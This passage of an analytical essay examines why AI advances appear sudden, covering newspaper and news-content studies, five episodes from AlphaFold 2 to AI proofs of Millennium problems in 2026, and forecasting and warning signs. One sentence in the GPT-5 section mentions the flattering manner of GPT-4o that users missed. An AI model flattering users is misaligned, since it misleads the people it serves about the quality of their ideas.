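Hype can also affect the technology itself. Shi and Herniman describe research on how shared expectations motivate developers and coordinate the many groups a new technology needs. If enthusiasm brings in money and skilled people, it may lead to lasting faster progress. An observer who dismissed all the early excitement as noise might then miss one cause of a real change.

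### Thirty years of AI in one newspaper

AI's supposed cycle of decline and revival is visible in three decades of *New York Times* coverage. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million articles published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph and judge whether it was really about AI, how optimistic it was, and whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears.

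The share of articles that discussed AI fell from 1987, when a slump known as an AI winter began, to a low in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Progress in computer chess, at least, did not follow this pattern. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, two years after the low in coverage, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity in chess ratings.

The rise from 2009 doesn't match a single technical event either. Fast and Horvitz say its cause is unclear, but they mention a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists on AI's long-term future. AlexNet's success in image recognition came three years after the rise began.

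Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the 30 years. The AI winter therefore appears in this newspaper mainly as a lack of coverage rather than as hostile coverage, which fits Gartner's old label of "visibility". A reader who saw few articles about AI in the 1990s might have thought that little was happening.

The workers also marked paragraphs that described AI as advancing more slowly than expected. The share of AI articles with this complaint was highest in 1988 and then declined, with a small rise towards the end of the period. Many of the later examples were about past disappointments. Over the same decades, the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled.

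The topics in the newspaper's AI coverage also kept changing. The keywords most closely linked to AI included space weapons in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, search engines in the 2000s and driverless vehicles after 2010. Unlike a specialist who followed chess ratings for twenty years, someone who learned about AI from these stories had no single measure to track, and so no trend against which to judge the next advance.

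Workers agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz also counted a hope or fear as present if one of the three workers marked it, because requiring two would have missed too many real cases. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about four-fifths of the marked paragraphs did express the concern. The study also covers only one newspaper, whose readers are not typical of the American public.

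### Where AI stories come from

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. More of the sources came from industry than from any other group. The coverage often amplified companies' claims about the value of AI and frequently gave little space to debates about its likely effects.

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles studied were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Companies choose when to make announcements, so their publicity schedules must have influenced when many readers heard about AI. However, the study predates ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT's release, far more people have had a chance to try AI, and governments, courts and schools have given reporters other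 reasons to write about it.

Newer studies cover many more articles because they use language models for most of the reading. These studies show more about the tone of AI news than about what prompts the coverage.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o to find articles that reported an effect of AI, good or bad, and about two-thirds did. When they sorted the harmful effects into a standard set of risk categories, social, economic and environmental risks were the most common overall. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to misuse by malicious people, and left-leaning outlets to social, economic and environmental harm.

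Two Americans who follow different outlets could therefore form different ideas of what AI does, even if both think it is advancing quickly. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified. Many of the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online, so the sample leans towards free news sites.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, but only 8,924 passed a filter for articles with AI as a central topic. Most of the others mentioned AI in passing or matched by accident, as articles about Air India did. A count of AI mentions could therefore rise steeply without a similar rise in serious reporting on AI.

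Piper and Pearman had two language models state the lesson a reader would draw from each article and judge the article's tone. For comparison, they did the same with 4,000 articles that had failed the filter. The lessons of North American articles about AI were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress and cooperation, than those of AI articles from elsewhere. An estimated 33 percent of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But 41 percent of the North American comparison articles were negative, so AI coverage there was less negative than coverage of other subjects.

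North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman controlled for tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. Much of the caution seems to be associated with North American journalism's generally darker tone, although a statistical adjustment can't prove the cause. English-language outlets in China or the Middle East are also a poor guide to what most people there read.

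A news story's tone is a poor guide to how fast it suggests AI is progressing. A warning that AI will soon replace lawyers and an article about a chatbot that can't count are both negative, but the first implies rapid progress and the second implies slow progress. Piper and Pearman's typical North American keywords include both "risk" and "skepticism", which could suggest opposite views of the speed of progress.

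### How a product launch could look like a jump

The usual explanation of how news makes progress look sudden is that reporters cover events such as product launches, which combine many small advances, so readers hear about the launches but not the advances.

The first step is well supported, at least for Britain before ChatGPT, where most AI articles were about something a company had just made or announced. Gartner's hype cycle also begins with an event that gets people talking. Reporters have much less to write about when a model's error rate falls slightly over a month.

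The second step is true of only some launches. A company that has worked on a model for a year has more improvements to announce than one that releases models every few weeks. A new name is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a new generation number but at first only a small lead over its predecessor on Epoch AI's index.

Launches have also become frequent. Gartner wrote in August 2025 that innovations and market-moving announcements in software engineering came every week. Someone who read about all of them would see progress in small steps, much as a specialist does, so the explanation holds only if general readers hear about a small share of the launches.

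This selection could make steady progress look like a series of jumps. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 5 percent a month, and editors run a major story only when the best model is twice as good as the one in their last story. Readers then get a story about every 14 months, and each one reports a doubling. If growth speeds up to 10 percent a month, the stories come about every seven months, but each still reports a doubling. Readers would notice the acceleration only if they remembered how long ago the last story appeared.

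News editors have to fill space on quiet days, compete with other outlets and drop technology stories during an election or a war. So more frequent stories about AI may mean faster progress, or just more interest in the subject.

The third step, that readers hear about the launch but not the earlier advances, is plausible but has less direct support. Many people who don't use AI depend on others' accounts of it, but an article about a launch can include a chart of earlier models or mention that a similar system did nearly as well three months before. A content study could test this step by recording how often articles about launches give an earlier result for comparison. The studies described above recorded subjects, sources, risks and tone instead.

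News coverage can also make an advance less surprising. If reporters promise too much too early, as they do at the peak of the hype cycle, readers may expect a technology years before it works and think it late when it arrives. But readers who lose interest after the first disappointment can miss the improvements that follow and then be shocked by the working product. The same early articles could lead to either reaction, depending on whether readers kept following the subject.

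### Whether coverage changes beliefs about speed

Even if news presents AI progress as a series of jumps, readers may not believe it. Fast and Horvitz used newspaper coverage as a stand-in for public opinion, and checked one of their findings against what people wrote themselves. They trained a program to recognise the fear of losing control of AI, then ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear became more common there, much as it had in the *New York Times*.

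This correlation has several possible explanations. News articles may have alarmed Reddit's users, reporters may have written about a worry that was already spreading, or reporters and users may have reacted to the same events. In 2015, for example, the newspaper reported that Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were worried about AI, but Reddit's users could have heard their warnings from many other sources. Fearing a loss of control is also different from believing that AI will advance quickly, since someone can fear losing control of machines they don't expect for a hundred years.

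Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage influenced public opinion, and argue that this matters especially for new technologies. That makes it more likely that coverage affects beliefs about AI. But most of the discussion is about whether people approve of a technology, want to use it or want governments to regulate it. A reader can become more hostile to AI without changing their mind about how quickly it is improving.

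An experiment could separate cause from correlation. Researchers could give everyone the same article about a new model, but add earlier models' scores for a random half of the readers. They would ask both groups how fast AI was improving and whether the new model was a break with the past. If readers who weren't shown the earlier scores reported a bigger break, the omission would be the reason. The frozen-lake experiments make this result plausible, although a news story, unlike a graph, can also influence readers through the reputation of the company and the newspaper.

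Interviewing the same people before and after a major launch would be closer to ordinary life. It would show whether beliefs changed when coverage did, but the people who read most about a launch would probably be those already interested in AI. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of reading about a new model from that of trying it, since many people can now do both on the same day.

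There is some reason to doubt that news coverage has a large, immediate effect. Heavy coverage of Sputnik taught people in Baltimore little about satellites, and the LEAP panel's public members barely changed their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 between summer 2025 and spring 2026. These forecasts are weak evidence because they don't show how much news the members read, and contradictory stories could have cancelled each other out. The forecasts also concern AI's impact by 2040 rather than its current pace of progress.

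News coverage may change what close followers of AI think the public believes more than it changes what the public believes. After Sputnik, officials misjudged public alarm because they gauged it by the volume of news. AI Digest's forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, perhaps for the same reason or perhaps because they judged the public by the people they knew.

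## AI episodes that divided opinion

Five episodes between 2020 and 2026 left people disagreeing about whether AI had made a sudden jump. They show how expectations, news coverage and access to good tools combine to affect people's views. For each, one can ask what the measures showed, what specialists said at the time, how the public or the markets reacted, and whose view later events support.

### AlphaFold 2

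Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take years. In 2020, Smithsonian Magazine reported that scientists had worked out about 170,000 shapes and that at least 200 million remained. Every two years, research teams test their programs for predicting shapes in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published.

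The contest's main score is the global distance test (GDT). Judges lay the predicted shape over the real one and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position:

GDT = average of the percentages of amino acids within 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 nanometres

The best team scored about 40 on the hardest proteins in 2016. DeepMind, Google's AI company, entered in 2018 and scored about 59. In November 2020 its new system, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall, with an average error of roughly the width of an atom.

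The GDT gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this rise. The rise isn't a large discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula either, because a straight line through the 2016 and 2018 scores reaches 78 in 2020, which puts AlphaFold 2 only about one year ahead. But two points are weak evidence of a trend, and DeepMind's own first entry had produced most of the line's slope. Someone who thought 2018 was a lucky year would have seen a much bigger jump in 2020.

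Many specialists did see AlphaFold2 as a discontinuity. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), a protein researcher's account of the protein-structure prediction contest, describes colleagues "yelling" that protein folding was solved. A contributor to Blopig, a blog by protein researchers at Oxford, had expected a solution to need further lines of research. About 72 hours after the announcement, the contributor wrote that their "scientific world" had been turned upside down and that they might need a new topic. John Moult, who helped found the contest, recalled that one surprising prediction made him wonder what was going on, and that three or four convinced him something very important had happened.

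General publications also covered the result. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* called it a "gargantuan leap" and noted that AlphaFold had beaten around 100 other teams. This coverage shows that editors noticed the result, but readers may not have. Most people had no use for a protein structure, and anyone who had never heard of the problem had no expectations that the solution could contradict. Americans who had never heard of a satellite before Sputnik were in a similar position.

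Later events mostly support the specialists. AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A threshold effect probably added to the excitement, because a prediction can sometimes replace an experiment if it is nearly as accurate, but not if it is only two-thirds as good. But the structural biologist Paul Adams, quoted in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, said that AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing". Such programs still can't simulate how proteins change over time or how they behave inside cells. The jump was in one well-defined task, so biologists working on other problems had less reason to notice it.

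### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two years after DeepMind's result, and this time it was mainly the public who saw a jump. Sam Altman reported a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023.

OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT early in 2022, and programmers could already use similar models before ChatGPT was released. The Decoder pointed out that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI had used human feedback to fine-tune earlier models. It said people with no previous contact with AI were amazed by ChatGPT, while professionals were less enthusiastic than they had been about GPT-3 in 2020.

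Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the professional view in January 2023. According to *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, he told a small online gathering that ChatGPT's techniques were not particularly innovative and called it "nothing revolutionary, although that's the way it's perceived in the public", but also "well put together". Popular Science reports that he said Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar models.

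Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, remarked that LeCun's claim sounded like a classic case of Silicon Valley sour grapes, but the claim was accurate about the techniques. A better question, raised in Popular Science, was where the similar tools from Google and Meta were. Those companies had mostly kept them inside their laboratories, so LeCun was comparing ChatGPT with systems the public couldn't use. Most new ChatGPT users could compare it only with much weaker chatbots or with nothing.

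It is hard to say how far ChatGPT was from any trend in capability, because Epoch AI's current index data begin in 2023. A close relative of the original model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored about 113. GPT-4, which OpenAI released 15 weeks after ChatGPT, scored 126. Both scores are uncertain by several points, but the 13-point gap equals about two years of progress at the pace that followed. The larger advance in ability therefore seems to have come with GPT-4, after the public had already decided that AI had changed.

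Access to AI jumped in November 2022, when ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser type a question and get an answer for free, without writing a program. The number of users reflects curiosity and convenience as well as ability, so a hundred million users don't show that AI had suddenly become more capable.

### DeepSeek

The argument over DeepSeek was mostly about cost. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17 percent of its market value in a day. Many people had heard that DeepSeek could do for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

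DeepSeek was close behind the leaders in capability. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index when the trend for the best reasoning models was about 142.3, which put it roughly ten weeks behind. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model from which the company built R1, had come out on 26 December and was about as far behind the trend for models without reasoning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the cost was on trend as well. His argument has four steps:

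1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year.
2. A model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should therefore cost about a quarter as much.
3. V3 was weaker than those models, by an amount that would halve the cost of training. A model like V3 should then cost about an eighth as much.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those American models, cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions. If it cost $30 million, for example, V3's $6 million was a fivefold saving, less than the eightfold saving the trend implied.

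Amodei also thought it was misleading to compare the $6 million figure with figures in the billions. The $6 million covered one training run, while the larger figures included chips, research and failed attempts. According to one report, DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion.

The first and third steps are open to question. The fourfold decline is Amodei's guess. In 2020, his team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year, though that estimate excluded better hardware and some other savings. V3 may not be weaker, since it scores three points above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index, although the difference is within the margin of error.

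Suppose the two models were equally good and Sonnet cost $30 million. At Amodei's fourfold rate, a fivefold saving takes about 14 months. By his account, Sonnet was only seven to ten months older, so V3 would have been four to seven months early. At the slower rate of 1.68, the same saving takes about three years, so V3 would have been more than two years early. That would be a notable achievement, but well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Amodei runs a competitor, wrote the essay to defend limits on chip exports to China, and didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

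Amodei considered DeepSeek's V3 the real innovation, and said Anthropic had taken notice of it a month before the markets reacted. R1 added a second stage of training that essentially copied what OpenAI had done with o1. Companies had only just begun to use that stage, so small amounts of money still bought large gains. R1 came out less than four weeks after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Anyone who followed only DeepSeek would have seen more than a year of progress, at the older pace, in under a month.

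Amodei suspects that R1 attracted so much attention because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 did not. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5*, adds that DeepSeek offered a clean app that spread quickly online, and that investors suddenly noticed several facts that specialists already knew. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that much of the reaction came from people who had missed many of the previous steps and were paying attention because the company was Chinese. He agreed that this was new, since no Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate such a cost reduction before.

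The fall in Nvidia's shares is ambiguous evidence of what investors believed. They may have thought that AI had advanced suddenly, that it would need fewer chips, or that other investors were about to sell. Amodei called the fall baffling because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models.

Later scores support the view that R1 was a good model from a company close behind the leaders, rather than a break in the trend. DeepSeek's next major model, V4-Pro, scored 149.2 when it came out in April 2026, nine months after the trend had reached that score. By then, DeepSeek was further behind than it had been in the week when it alarmed investors.

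### GPT-5

Thezvi called the reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", because people underrated a leading model for much the same reasons they had overrated DeepSeek's R1.

On the day GPT-5 launched, Krietzberg (2025) described it in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* as an upgrade rather than a great leap. An AI researcher told him that the model was better but a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". Five days later, Al-Sibai's *Large Lemon Model* collected verdicts from the technology press, including one from Axios that GPT-5 had "landed with a thud". In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport wrote that many had hoped for a leap like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that the product "seemed to be just fine".

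METR's time horizon gives a different impression. In the table, the first two gains come from Epoch AI, and the last two come from METR results that tdko (2025) quoted in a forum comment. The doubling times follow from the models' release dates.

| Comparison | Gain in time horizon | Time between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with GPT-3 | 36 times | 33 months | 6.4 months |
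| GPT-5 with GPT-4 | 25 times | 29 months | 6.2 months |
| GPT-5 with OpenAI's o3 | 1.5 times | 16 weeks | 6.5 months |
| GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, the previous record holder | 1.25 times | 4 weeks | 3 months |

By this measure, progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was as fast as progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0, against a trend value of 150.1. Epoch AI fitted the trend line a year later, with GPT-5 as one of its 13 data points, so some agreement was inevitable. But if GPT-5 had marked the start of a slowdown, later models would have fallen below the line, and they stayed close to it.

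In *GPT-5*, written at the model's launch, the forecaster Wildeford also judged it in line with past trends on METR's test and on FrontierMath. But he noted that it did no better than Grok 4 on a set of abstract puzzles and scored below a Claude model on a coding measure.

Disappointment with GPT-5 depended partly on which earlier model people compared it with. The improvement over the original GPT-4 was enormous. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* notes that GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 percent of the problems in a demanding coding test and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. But most of that progress had already come with o3, and GPT-5 scored only three index points higher than o3. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that progress had felt slow for a while because releases were frequent and each brought a smaller improvement. thezvi quotes one commentator who thought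 OpenAI should have given o3 the name GPT-5.

The name also suggested a leap in computing power. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much for the main stage of training, according to an observer quoted by Transformer, but the step to GPT-5 did not. OpenAI had aimed instead to make the model cheap and widely available.

GPT-5's launch went badly. Thezvi lists usage limits, missing features and a faulty router, the program that decides which version of the model answers each question. Many people therefore judged GPT-5 by its fast version and never saw the one that reasons at length. Others missed the flattering manner of GPT-4o, the model it replaced. These complaints about the product were reasonable, but they were weak evidence about the pace of AI progress.

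Some specialists had better reasons to be disappointed. Ryan_greenblatt had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and when it didn't come, considered full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely. For someone who expects a break from the trend, a model on the trend is evidence that progress is slower than expected, but not that it has stopped.

The broader conclusion spread well beyond the people who had tested the model. Thezvi quotes Dave Kasten, a policy specialist, who said that "tons of people who barely use AI" in Washington had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. But scores on Epoch AI's index had risen another five points by December 2025 and more than 12 by June 2026, close to the earlier pace. The critics had a stronger case about usefulness. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* cites METR research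 from the same period in which AI agents often wrote working code that programmers couldn't use without further changes.

### Mathematics, 2025 to 2026

In mathematics, experts were often the most surprised. After AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether AI was clearly on track to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and answered "Obviously not" (Willison, 2025). He noted that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He acknowledged that some of the remaining obstacles might fall soon, and AI proved the hypothesis 16 months later.

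People can see either a steady rise or a sharp break in the same benchmark scores. On FrontierMath, the best score went from 2 percent in late 2024 to 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On an S-shaped curve of the kind Epoch AI uses, the gain in ability between two scores depends on the change in log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. On this scale, the rise from 2 to 40 percent is a gain of 3.5 in about 13 months, and the rise from 40 to 94 percent is a gain of 3.2 in about nine months, so progress became roughly a third faster.

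If one starts from the roughly 25 percent that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, the gain in 2025 shrinks to about 0.7, and progress in 2026 was more than five times as fast. OpenAI announced that score before it released o3, so people who trusted the announcement saw progress nearly stop and then speed up sharply, while those who ignored it saw a fairly steady climb.

The results outside benchmarks looked far more abrupt. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the change to about the middle of May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems then unsolved. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes produce infinite values. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million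 Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using a model unavailable to the public. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

A proof is all-or-nothing, so a problem can stay open through years of improvement and then be solved within days. The amount of work also mattered. The agents took 88 hours, which comes to about 100 years of continuous work if all 10,000 ran throughout. A single agent using the same model for 88 hours might have found nothing. Part of the jump may therefore have come from the decision to use so much computing power on one problem.

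In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They criticised how AI companies were behaving, but also stated that AI's mathematical abilities had "improved dramatically" within a few months. They had no reason to flatter the companies, which makes their judgment more credible.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a longer build-up. He recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He heard the first rumblings a decade ago, when the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. They grew louder with language models and became a "crescendo" in 2026. He also complains about people who dismiss each achievement once it has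 happened and promise to reconsider after the next one, a habit that would prevent them from ever reporting a jump of any size.

Researchers at AI laboratories could be surprised too. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher soon after the Navier–Stokes result, takes its subtitle from Brown's remark that he never wants to underestimate AI again.

#### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

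Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, was also surprised. He says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the disagreement. In Patel's account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high school competition in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard in 2025, solved some lesser-known open problems early in 2026 and then solved a Millennium problem. Each milestone is either met or not, so the list may make the change look more sudden than a continuous score would. But each milestone is also much harder than the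 last, and the yes-or-no format can't explain that.

Patel then extends the argument from mathematics to AI research. AI has improved most at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. It solves them through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, so an AI that only proves theorems does part of their job. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models, and they will use one that works even if nobody understands why. Patel therefore expects the same skills to matter more in AI research than in mathematics.

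Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. Another weak point in his comparison of mathematics with AI research is that Lean can check a finished proof with little computing power and give a definite answer, whereas testing an idea for training a large model can take a lot of computing power and give an unclear one. But Patel has other evidence, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year before.

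In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) quotes a reader named Jim, who asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day. Jim did, and he said "this is not what I am seeing at all." Jim and Patel could both be right, because the best mathematical results came from an unreleased model running as thousands of agents, and a worker with an ordinary subscription had no way to see that at work.

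#### Who saw it coming

Some mathematicians changed their minds before the summer. In March 2025, Litt bet that AI would not, by 2030, independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which make sense only if he thought AI had less than a one-in-four chance. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He said he had revised his timelines slowly over the year, so the specialist who answered "obviously not" had mostly changed his mind seven months before the Navier–Stokes result.

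By the spring, others were preparing for a large change. In a March talk, *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians*, Yang, Mulat and Chen (2026) presented Kyler Siegel's framework for a future with mathematical superintelligence. In April, Bessis (2026) argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Bessis valued the clarity that mathematicians gain more than the theorems they publish, so he thought AI could overturn the profession's system of rewards without replacing its purpose. By June, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, were discussing whether people would understand an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

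These people predicted the direction of progress, but most gave no date, and they had already seen AI solve easier open problems. Their predictions were still much better than those of the AI researchers whose median date for such a breakthrough was about 2054.

The general public could see little of this. News outlets reported the Navier–Stokes solution, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) says that even mathematicians had learned very little from its dense 166 pages. In October OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics together. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them. One paper gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly to analyse signals. Going by its formula alone, the method saves less than a billionth of the work on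 a billion data points, so an engineer could ignore a theoretical result that a specialist could call astonishing.

By the end of November AI had also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the original conjecture. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes researchers as both fascinated and uneasy, where such a result would normally excite them. It is too early to know how sharp the break will look in ten years. Releasing hundreds of papers at once also hides the order of the results, and a record of when AI solved each problem might show a steeper or smoother rise than the announcements did.

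### Comparing the episodes

In protein folding and mathematics, specialists saw a larger jump than the public did. They knew from long experience how hard the remaining problems were, so they had definite expectations, which AI overturned, much as the new superconductors surprised physicists in 1986. With ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the public saw the larger jump, because specialists recognised earlier work that most other people had not seen.

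Five famous cases can't show how often experts and the public disagree, because they were chosen in hindsight and people remember them for spectacular results or extreme reactions. Epoch AI's index lists well over a hundred models released since 2023, and most of them caused no public argument about whether AI had advanced suddenly.

The quoted reactions may not be typical either. Journalists look for people with strong opinions, and a researcher who is shocked by a result is more likely to write a blog post than one who is unimpressed. LeCun and Amodei were both talking about competitors. The evidence about the public is even weaker, since it consists mostly of user numbers, share prices and press coverage. The table therefore lists recorded reactions rather than survey results.

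| Episode | What the measures showed | Did specialists see a jump? | Did the public or markets see one? | What later events support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | A large rise, about one year ahead of a very short trend | Many did | Unclear, despite press coverage | A real jump in one task |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | No good earlier trend; GPT-4 probably a bigger advance | Many did not | Yes, judging by its rapid adoption | A jump in access more than in ability |
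| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | About ten weeks behind the leading trend; cost disputed | Amodei and some others did not | Markets reacted as if to a shock | A strong follower, not a break in the trend |
| GPT-5, 2025 | On trend or slightly above it | Mostly not, and some had hoped for one | No, and many saw a slowdown | Continued progress at a similar pace |
| Mathematics, 2025–2026 | Faster progress, by an amount that depends on the starting point | Many did, though a few had expected it | Unclear, with few effects on daily life | A real change in what AI can prove; its sharpness is still uncertain |

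## Forecasts, warning signs and public response

After each of the five episodes, people disagreed about how sudden the advance was, partly because few of them had written down what they expected. Forecasters can fix that fairly easily. Governments and companies have the harder task of deciding in advance which developments would make them act.

### Forecasts that later results can test

A forecast is easiest to score if it names a measure, gives the past trend and states the expected pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, does all three. The post estimates that AI's time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing power, because a share that is already large can't be multiplied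 many times over. Readers can check this reason as well as the result. The two growth rates correspond to doubling times of about 110 and 230 days, a format that helped students in the epidemic experiments.

Forecasters should also give separate odds for a jump in level and a change in growth rate, because the two can look alike for a long time. The table shows how much a time horizon that has been doubling every 131 days would grow in three cases.

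| What happens | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| The time horizon doubles at once, then the old pace resumes | 5.3 times | 14 times | 95 times |
| The doubling time falls to 89 days | 4.1 times | 17 times | 295 times |

After one year, the jump and the change of rate give results so close that the difference could fall within METR's margin of error for a single model. After two years, the change of rate gives a result three times as large as the jump does. A forecaster who averages the old trend and a faster one predicts a pace that neither possibility would produce.

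Todd raises a similar question about revenue. The AI industry's combined revenue has grown faster as Anthropic's share of it has risen. Once Anthropic earns most of that revenue, its own revenue may keep growing tenfold a year, which would accelerate growth for the industry as a whole, or its growth may slow. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each outcome before the figures arrive.

Recording what would count as a surprise also helps. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered tentatively. They named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd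 schemas, a test of common sense on which AI had recently scored 50 to 60 percent. A few months later, AI made an unexpectedly big advance on that test, although it fell short of 80 percent. The prediction still held, but its author now had a good reason to be less sure of it.

Even a sound forecast can surprise people. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears, but the chance of rolling a 1 in the first ten rolls is 40 percent. If some advances in AI depend on insights that come unpredictably, a forecaster who gives only an expected date leaves out the substantial chance that they arrive early.

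### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky's main argument is about how people react to danger in groups. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. People don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while they watch how others react, and everyone else looks calm to them.

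Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone who hears the alarm knows that others have heard it too, so people can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent. There would be plenty of warning signs, but people could always argue about what they meant.

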